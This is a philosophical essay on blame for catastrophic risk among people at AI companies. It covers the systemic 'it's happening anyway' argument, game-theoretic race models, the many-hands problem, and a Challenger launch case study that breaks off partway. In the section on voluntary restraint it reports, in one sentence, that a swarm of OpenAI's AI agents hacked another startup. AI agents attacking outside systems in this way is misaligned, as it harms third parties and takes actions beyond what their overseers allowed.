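# Systemic and individual responsibility for catastrophic harm, and the moral position of people who work in dangerous industries

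## What it means to be responsible for a catastrophe

Writers in moral philosophy and law disagree about who is to blame for disasters to which many people contribute, mostly by doing their jobs. These disasters include industrial accidents, unsafe products, wars and, more recently, the possible effects of very capable AI. Some writers blame the people who run and staff the organisations involved. Others hold the systemic view, which is that competition, incentives and institutions explain these harms best because they would drive almost anyone in the same position to act the same way. On this view, the individuals are not to blame, or are much less to blame than they seem.

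Suppose an engineer at a company that builds the most capable AI models thinks the product may kill everyone, but that her own work hardly changes the odds. She reasons that if she resigned, the company would carry on without her, and if it closed, a rival would build the same thing. So she stays, on a salary of six or seven figures. Her reasoning comes from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

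Real people come close to the sketch. In September 2026, three researchers from the AI company Anthropic, one of whom had just resigned, said publicly that the people building AI believe it could cause human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned, said that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. This position is coherent. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* points out that a person can strongly want humanity to survive and still add to the danger, if the work benefits her and she expects others to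 create the danger anyway.

### Four senses of the word

Whether the engineer is responsible depends on what "responsible" means, and a shipwreck makes the meanings easier to tell apart. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* uses a ship's captain as an example. Suppose his ferry strikes a rock at night and forty passengers drown.

Suppose a captain orders a turn, and his ship is wrecked on a rock with the loss of several lives. His order was one cause of the wreck, along with the current and the rock. Being a cause is enough for causal responsibility, so even a faulty gasket can be causally responsible for a breakdown. Blameworthiness means deserving blame for something one did or failed to do. If the captain was drunk or never looked at the chart, he is blameworthy for the deaths. If the chart showed open water where the rock was, he probably isn't blameworthy, though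 his order was still a cause of the wreck.

Legal liability concerns what a court may impose, and a person can be liable without being to blame. Under rules of strict liability, a court holds a defendant answerable for certain harms even if he could have done nothing to prevent them. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein offers one rationale. When a risk turns into a loss, somebody bears it, and the law has to decide whether the loss should stay with the person it happened to fall on. So the ferry company might owe the families money even though nobody on board or ashore is to blame.

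Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help put something right, whether or not one is to blame for it. While the ferry is sinking, the captain must get people into the boats, even if an error in the chart caused the accident. The crew of a passing trawler must help too, though they had no part in causing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), this kind of responsibility extends to preventing the harm from happening again, so somebody must mark the rock afterwards.

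People arguing about AI easily shift from one sense of responsibility to another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their answers give some guidance on who should act and who should answer for failures, but they don't settle whether any particular engineer deserves blame. A columnist at The Register, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, wants new laws to jail executives when their models do harm, which is a proposal about legal liability. The systemic view is about who deserves blame, so even if it is correct, the engineer may still have a duty to help reduce the danger.

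### What blame requires

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over her action and been aware of the right things when she acted. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary stands on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault.

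The relevant awareness seems to cover what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. The engineer has much of this awareness. She doesn't know that AI will kill everyone, but many philosophers think blame doesn't require knowledge. Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar in its place. Dorfman didn't know the powder was arsenic, because he had no good grounds for thinking so, but he is no less to blame for her death. Several philosophers also hold that a fairly general belief is enough, such as the belief that someone might be harmed. The engineer has a better defence on moral significance, because she may sincerely think her work is right overall. Philosophers disagree about whether that protects someone from blame when she is aware of the facts that make her act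 wrong.

The race between companies affects how much control an engineer has. Aristotle counted coercion and force of circumstances among the things that excuse, but nobody is forcing the engineer to stay in her job. If she is right about the race, though, she can't control whether the catastrophe happens. She can therefore plead only that her choice would have made no difference to the outcome.

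That plea could be a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, or an excuse, which reduces or removes the blame for a wrongful act. A captain who runs his ferry onto the rocks to avoid cutting a crowded launch in half has a justification, while the captain with the false chart has an excuse.

People in the AI industry tend to mix justifications with excuses when they explain their work. In Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*, Samuel Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic (work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors), says that companies keep building because of commercial incentives and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build the technology less safely or abuse it. The belief about rivals, if it is true, might justify the work. Commercial incentives could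 at most excuse it, by making it hard for people to do the right thing. Anyone who uses Marks's explanation as a defence has to decide whether they are claiming that the work is right or only that it is understandable.

### The systemic argument

Coxon asked his fellow researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", Fortune (2026) reported. Those three words are the core of the systemic view. Set out in full, the argument runs:

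1. The harm would have come about whoever held the positions involved.
2. If so, no holder of those positions is to blame for it.
3. So no one is to blame for it.

Premise 1 is a structural explanation, meaning that it explains an outcome by people's positions and the constraints on them rather than by who they are. Historians, economists and psychologists can test it. Premise 2 is a moral claim, so evidence about incentives cannot establish it.

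Either premise can be true while the other is false. If the ferry company pays its captains by the crossing, and every captain on the roster would have sailed into thick fog that night, premise 1 is true. Most people would still blame the captain who sailed knowing the danger, so they reject premise 2. If the other captains would have stayed in port, premise 1 is false, and the argument fails even for someone who accepts the moral principle in premise 2.

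A thought experiment published by Harry Frankfurt in 1969, and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, gives a well-known reason to doubt premise 2. Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and will interfere with his deliberation if he wavers. Jones doesn't waver, so he acts for his own reasons and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black can't be certain in advance what Jones will do unless something already determines it, in which case anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible.

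Unlike Jones, the engineer could leave, but the comparison is still useful. If she builds the model because she likes the work and the money, the rivals are like Black in that they ensure the outcome without being the reason she acts. If she builds it because of the rivals, the comparison is weaker.

In premise 1, "whoever held the positions" has to mean anyone likely to hold them, given whom the companies hire and what they reward. It can't mean anyone at all, because if people who refused to build the product filled every post in every AI company, there would be no product. Even if each employee is replaceable, it doesn't follow that all of them are replaceable at once. The step to the conclusion also assumes that neither the company itself nor anyone outside the positions is to blame, although some philosophers think an organisation can bear blame of its own.

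In a weaker version of the argument, premise 2 says only that each holder of a position is less to blame than she would be if the harm had depended on her. The conclusion is then that blame shrinks without disappearing, which is much easier to believe. A captain who sails into fog because he will otherwise lose his wages is less to blame than one who does it for the thrill, but that is because of the pressure on him, not because other captains would have sailed. Strong pressure and ready replacements usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute to the replacements an excuse that comes from the pressure.

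Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, rejects the whole approach in an online post about people who work in AI, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize...* He argues that people direct moral judgment at people, not at "Moloch", a nickname for runaway competition, and that critics who won't call AI developers evil seem not to believe their own warnings. This falls short as an objection to premise 2, because it concerns how people in fact judge and what stigma would achieve. Philosophers such as Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart did justify blame by its good effects, but critics object that such a theory can recommend blaming someone everybody knows is innocent. One reply to Miller more helpfully distinguishes a person who has done evil from a person who is evil. Rejecting the systemic view means saying that the engineer may be to blame for her work, but it implies nothing about the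 rest of her character.

### Blame before any harm

Unlike the ferry's passengers, who died, the people whom the engineer's work endangers are still alive. Almost none of them agreed to the risk, and the disaster may never happen. If humans did go extinct, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry, so people can only assign blame for extinction beforehand.

People can deserve blame before a catastrophe happens, because they can deserve it for imposing a risk as well as for causing harm. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* sets out the argument that if two people impose the same unjustified risk and only one of them kills someone, they are morally equal, because the only difference between them is luck, which nobody controls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition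 for Moral Responsibility*, Michael Zimmerman denies that even foreseen consequences add to the blame a person bears for deciding to act wrongly. Criminal law gives outcomes more weight and punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder, but under either approach the drunk driver who hits nobody is still at fault.

It is harder to say what makes imposing a risk wrong. Nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, so a right never to be put at risk would forbid ordinary life. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers accept some right against being put at risk, but that attempts to define it run into notorious puzzles. According to a review in Jotwell, John Oberdiek holds that imposing a risk is wrong on its face even if no injury follows, and apart from any distress it causes. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk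 of Harm Harms*, argues that a person can act wrongly and culpably before any harm occurs, but her argument covers only people who raise a risk because they want the harm. The engineer dreads the harm, so she is closer to a man in one of Placani's examples, who puts obstacles on a drag-race course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Placani says that this kind of act can also be wrong, but does not argue for that claim in the paper.

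Whether the drivers were wronged depends largely on whether they agreed to the obstacles, since consent can cancel a wrong. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes residents of Chandler, Arizona, who threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested on their streets, partly because they feared the cars made the streets unsafe. The same complaint applies to AI on a far larger scale. Even if the benefits outweigh the risks, as some AI leaders believe, NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* says the decision arguably deserves a more democratic process.

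The engineer can hardly excuse herself by appealing to the puzzles about trivial risks if her estimate is anything like Hubinger's. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 AI risks and rated five of them as more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, even assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. Many frameworks for governing risk would class a chance that high over five years as intolerable.

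For a harm that hasn't happened, premise 1 has to be that the *risk* would have been just as high whoever held the positions. That is harder to establish, because a ship either sinks or doesn't, but its risk of sinking can change by a very small amount, and one careful or careless engineer might change it.

### Two senses of moral standing

The "moral standing" of someone who works at an AI company can mean how blameworthy she is, or whether she is entitled to blame other people, which philosophers call standing to blame. Hypocrisy is the usual threat to standing to blame. In R. Jay Wallace's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, hypocrites shield themselves from the blame they direct at others in the same moral position, and so deny that people have equal standing. Some philosophers think a hypocrite can recover her standing to blame by blaming herself as well.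 Macalester Bell doubts that hypocrites lose it, since arrogant blamers don't clearly lose theirs. An engineer who lacks this standing may still be right that a rival company is reckless.

This is a problem for anyone who combines the systemic argument with the belief that rivals are less responsible. If the race excuses the engineer, it excuses the rivals' engineers too, because they can also say that someone else would have taken their place. If she accepts the excuse for herself but denies it to them, she blames them hypocritically. And if she thinks they are to blame despite the race, she has given up premise 2 and needs another defence of her own work.

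## Whether competition and incentives explain catastrophic risk

Applied to AI, premise 1 of the systemic argument means that other founders, executives and engineers in the same competition would have created about the same danger. Philosophers of social science have a fairly clear idea of when a structural explanation like this is true.

### Replacing the people

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel describes a teacher who decides before an exam to award exactly one A. Mary gets it because she writes the best paper. Her paper explains why she got the A and her classmates didn't, but not why the class has only one A. The grading rule explains that, because the teacher would have given the A to someone else if Mary had dropped the course.

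Sally Haslanger applies the idea to social life in *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016). In her example, Larry and Lisa are a couple who are equally talented and have no prejudices about gender roles. They can't afford child care, and women where they live earn less than men, so Lisa gives up her job when their baby arrives. Lisa's preferences explain little about why women there tend to leave work, since most women in her position would do the same.

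Such explanations are compatible with explanations about individuals, as Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argued in papers from the early 1990s. When a sealed flask of boiling water cracks, a particular molecule breaks a bond in the glass, but the temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit call the explanation that cites temperature a program explanation, because the temperature ensures the result roughly as a computer program does, while particular molecules carry it out. Both explanations of the crack are true. Competition might likewise ensure that somebody builds dangerous AI, and the people who build it would still help cause the danger.

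One can test a structural explanation by asking whether the outcome would be the same if different people held the same positions under the same constraints. The answer depends on how one describes the outcome. Replacing every chief executive in the industry might not change the fact that some company builds AI that could kill everyone, but it might change how fast companies build it and how much they test it. Since the catastrophe is still only a risk, pace and care matter as much as whether anyone builds such AI at all.

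### How a race makes people careless

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the nickname "Moloch". In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month, but each also pollutes the water enough to cost every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. If they all run a filter that costs $300 a month, they each make $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off makes $999. The others notice and do the same, and the lake is soon polluted again.

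None of these farmers has to be wicked for the lake to be polluted. Alexander adds that competitors who won't sacrifice something for an advantage tend to lose to those who will. This supports premise 1 because it applies even to people with scruples. A farmer who keeps his filter running while everyone else pollutes may go bankrupt, and then his scruples make no difference to the lake's pollution.

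Differences of opinion can have a similar effect even without temptation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Even if everyone running them tried to be responsible, they would disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious could decide for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

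*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 to the winner, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

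Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%, rising to 80% with five teams.

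Knowledge of the teams' capabilities increases the danger. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks. The chance is also two thirds if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a rival close behind can't be very cautious and stay ahead. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

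The model gives premise 1 less support than it seems to. The teams have no option of not building, so the model assumes, rather than shows, that someone would build dangerous AI whoever ran the companies. Enmity also depends partly on the people involved. If *e* is halved to 0.5 in the two-team case, both teams choose full safety and the risk disappears. Some enmity does come from the situation, since anyone might fear living under a rival's power. But if two chief executives who loathed each other were replaced by two who merely wanted to win, the danger would fall, so it matters who runs the companies.

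### Racing when racing doesn't pay

A smaller example makes it easier to see what a race requires. Two companies each choose to be careful or to rush. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. A company that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves its careful rival with 0. Now suppose rushing alone also endangers the company that does it, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. The table gives one company's payoffs.

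| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, without the shared danger | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, with the shared danger | 2 | 1 |

Without the shared danger, a company's payoff from rushing is exactly 1 higher than from being careful, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its structure fully explains the rushing, because any self-interested person in charge of either company would rush. With the shared danger, being careful is best if the rival is careful, and rushing is best if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A company should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. It is stable for both companies to be careful and also for both to rush, so explaining why they end up in the worse outcome requires their beliefs about each other as well as the payoffs.

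An online post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, calculates how much danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when two sides could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the loss from doom, and *q* the chance that the winner's AI causes doom. If nobody builds, both sides get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game therefore becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, or 10% if doom is nine times as bad.

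*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. On fairly modest assumptions, that estimate means he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. A reader of the post objected that winning might let an ageing executive live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* enormous. That could be right about some executives, but then the game they are playing depends on what they want, and someone who wants other things could be playing a different one.

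Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the fact that companies are racing doesn't show that racing serves their interests. She imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake. She also imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. People use the supposed race to justify imposing huge risks on others and giving up on coordination, and Grace argues that both justifications work only if the incentives themselves reward racing.

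One reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* replied that the competitors live in one city and are pulling the horses into different districts. If so, a competitor that keeps its own horse outside is still exposed to the soldiers in its neighbour's. This is a fair correction, and it explains why rushing can still be the best response to a rival who rushes. It also gives every competitor a stronger reason to get its rivals to stop.

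Speed isn't always the best response to a rival who rushes. In one of the rough models in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), badly made AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. Under these assumptions, a player does best to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, but she uses it to show that the best strategy varies a great deal with plausible changes in the numbers.

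### Later models

Economists have since modelled companies that can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each stop for good. When the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, the race ends at a definite point. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks the other is probably the kind that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

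The earlier finding that information adds danger differs from this one because the models make different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, whereas the firms in this model can reward a rival's restraint with their own. AI companies do react to each other, over months and sometimes days, so the newer model's assumption looks closer to the truth.

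*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can pause and start again. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, holding back is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. The firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to society's losses. A firm's incentives therefore depend partly on whether its chief executive minds killing people or only losing money.

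Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach similar results for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. States that are nearly level tend to race unless they think losing control of AI would be very harmful. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other keeps going in the hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual halt is small but growing, as more people come to see loss of control as a serious danger.

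*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides the strongest modelling support for the systemic view. It models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their own joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost.

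Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and the numbers are illustrative. A bigger problem for premise 1 is that Gan sets the strength of the contest so that companies find it worth putting half their computing power into research. The model therefore shows how strong the competitive pull would have to be if racing served each company's interests, but it can't be used to answer Grace's question of whether racing does serve them.

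### The pressure on AI companies

Some of the competitive pressure is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company bears only part of the cost when its product harms outsiders, and that it may lose customers to a less careful rival if it delays a release for more testing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. So a competitor's position in the race explains some of its carelessness, which also means the leader has less of an excuse.

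Competition can encourage spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on one provider's AI. It finds that competition in safety spending leads these firms to spend more on safety, but that competition in the market lowers the profits they would use to fund it.

OpenAI is good evidence for the structural side because it began as a non-profit. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, describes how OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary once large sums were at stake, and how Microsoft broke most of its own principles on responsible AI when competition intensified. In both cases the organisation's behaviour changed when its incentives did, as one would expect if incentives drove it. Anthropic also has investors to satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it has been preparing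 to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

Governments add to the pressure. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the proposal a Cold War playbook. Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, but Gan observes that it does not limit the speed of development.

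Antitrust law may also make it harder for companies to slow down together. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In a stag hunt, the threat of such a lawsuit is damaging because companies need to reassure each other before they can hold back. The threat doesn't apply to a company that slows down on its own, since the subscribers object to an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies needn't wait for an antitrust exemption to start working together on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

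### The choices leaders have made

Several of the people in the race helped create it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence shortly before he co-founded OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence. A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, also started an AI company and explained that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

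The replacement test works badly on founders, because a founder who stays out leaves no vacancy for someone else to fill. Musk may well be right that powerful AI was coming anyway, but without him there would probably have been one competitor fewer, and in most versions of the Armstrong model that means less danger. The founders also brought some of the enmity. Musk fell out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether human extinction would be acceptable for the sake of progress in AI. So the founders helped determine how many companies are racing and how much they distrust each other, both of which the systemic view treats as fixed.

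Rivalry with China can't explain the early decisions either. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI researchers now answer worried parents by pointing to China, but that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. The rivalry might still be a good reason to stay in the race.

Investors have less control over Anthropic's leaders than over most executives. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the company's October 2026 filing to go public describes a single share, held through a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A trust elects those directors. Ordinary shareholders couldn't vote the founders out for slowing down. But they could sell their shares or refuse to put in more money, and a frontier AI developer needs a great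 deal of money, so the founders still face market pressure.

The leaders' statements fit a stag hunt fairly well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. That same month Amodei published an essay which, in Quartz's summary, argued that the prize is so glittering that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. This greatly weakens sceptics' earlier objection that the companies were not lobbying for a rule to bind them all, as they would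 if they felt trapped.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he argued an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could cut the risk substantially. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Altman's promise was modest, but it shows that one leader's move can change another's within hours, which shouldn't happen if the race dictates what everybody does.

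OpenAI has also held back voluntarily. NDTV reported that it paused its most advanced training after a swarm of its AI agents hacked another startup. The Indian Express reported that the pause on GPT-6 Astra lasted a little over two weeks, and said in September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company added new safeguards. Two weeks is short, and OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to look careful after the hack. Still, it survived the delay. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 75%, and it would fall by about two percentage points if all three companies took an extra month. Even short delays therefore help if the danger is anywhere near that large.

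History suggests that commercial pressure is weaker than people in a race tend to think. Grace's 2022 essay lists technologies that look valuable but that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, the genetic modification of humans and some early experiments with recombinant DNA. Countries often adopted similar limits without a treaty. Much of this restraint came from regulators and professional bodies, which changed the constraints on everyone, so it is stronger evidence against the idea that technology is unstoppable than against structural explanations. None of these cases involved nearly as much money as is now going into AI.

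### Builders who accept the risk

A simpler explanation is that people build dangerous AI because they think the danger is small or worth it. Musk has said that AI will most likely be good for humanity. After giving his 10 to 25% estimate of the risk, Amodei stressed the 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. NDTV describes others who think they can only learn to make AI safe by building it, much as engineers can't fully test a spacecraft on the ground. People with these beliefs would keep building AI even without rivals, though perhaps more slowly.

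Yudkowsky and Soares think such explanations account for more than competition does. They describe a field that has grown used to risks no bridge engineer would accept, and founders who became attached to a hopeful idea about how to control AI. They also suspect that many executives who talk about the end of the world don't quite believe it. These are guesses about what other people think, but both say they spoke to many of them before the companies existed.

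Economic theory leaves room for this explanation too. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm whose rival never got off the ground would push the technology forward until the risk outweighed the extra profit, so competition accounts only for whatever happens beyond that point. In Gan's model the contest for the prize explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule when full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but only 44% when that chance is 25%. (Both figures are averages, because the answer depends on which cause one removes first.)

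A defender of premise 1 can reply that the system produces optimism. People who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone didn't found AI companies, and investors wouldn't have backed them if they had tried. If a board replaced an optimistic chief executive, it would realistically choose another optimist. I suspect this reply has considerable merit.

But it makes the risk depend on what leaders believe, and it can't apply to founders who control their own boards, because no one else can replace them.

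### Executives and engineers

For a chief executive, premise 1 is most plausible as a claim about whether anyone builds very capable AI. With dozens of research programmes and two governments unwilling to slow down, removing any one executive would probably not have prevented it. The premise is much weaker as a claim about the size of the risk. Alberto describes a frontier dominated by two American companies, so what each leader does largely shapes the other's situation. The leader of a company that is ahead can delay a model, open it to outside evaluators or offer to match a rival's restraint. The leader of a company in fourth place has less room, since slowing down may take it out of the race, but can still decide not to enter or not to speed up.

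The engineer, by contrast, doesn't choose her company's speed, and rival companies won't respond to anything she does on her own. If she leaves, her employer will probably hire someone else, though the replacement's work might differ from hers. So for most staff, premise 1 is nearly true, both about whether the AI gets built and about how dangerous it is. It is less true for someone who decides whether a model is safe to release, because a stricter or laxer person in that job could change what the company does. It isn't true for the staff as a whole, because no company could replace them all at once.

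## Blame inside large organisations

The danger an AI company creates can depend on its staff as a whole but on hardly anyone in particular, which makes it hard to know whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Large companies share it with the governments he was writing about, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

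### Blaming the top, or blaming everyone

One response is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of command. Thompson objects that leaders control their subordinates only imperfectly, so this can mean blaming people for things they couldn't have prevented. It can also let leaders off lightly. According to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the paper, politicians readily "accept full responsibility" for a subordinate's mistake because this cuts short the inquiry into who was at fault.

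Another response is to blame everyone equally, or to blame only the organisation. Under either approach, an official who protested against a bad policy is as much to blame as one who pushed it through. People can also use faults in how the organisation works as excuses, even when somebody could have fixed them.

Thompson would judge each person separately. An official is responsible for an outcome if she helped cause it and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) applies these conditions to disasters such as oil spills. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from a spill, but it may be easy to find the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. It helps to describe the outcome narrowly. An executive can't plead ignorance just because he didn't know which procedure the drilling team would neglect.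 If the team had strong incentives to finish fast, he should have known that somebody would probably neglect one.

Thompson also doesn't accept "I had no choice" from someone who merely disliked all the choices. Regulators may have had to allow deep-water drilling, but they could have made the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a chief executive who can't end the AI race can still decide how thoroughly to test a model.

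Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry taking this approach has identified everyone who made a mistake, the damage may look far out of proportion to their combined mistakes.

### The *Challenger* launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a good test of this approach, because people at several levels of two organisations took part in the decision to launch and later testified about it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed the joint. The air that morning was only a few degrees above freezing, making this by far NASA's coldest shuttle launch up to then.

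Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had long worried about the joint. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo the previous July that it could fail and kill a crew. The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol held a conference call with managers at two NASA centres. Boisjoly and a colleague explained that the worst leak so far had come on the coldest launch, a year earlier, when the rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

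The NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconsistent, since gas had also leaked past the rings on a launch at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Another manager, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves, and the discussion lasted about half an hour.

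Boisjoly and his colleague went through their evidence again during the break, but stopped when they saw that they were getting nowhere. Jerald Mason, the most senior of the four Thiokol managers in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave in, and the four agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and was at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the new recommendation, so Joseph Kilminster, one of the four, signed it. Mulloy didn't mention the engineers' objections to the senior NASA officials who made the final decision.

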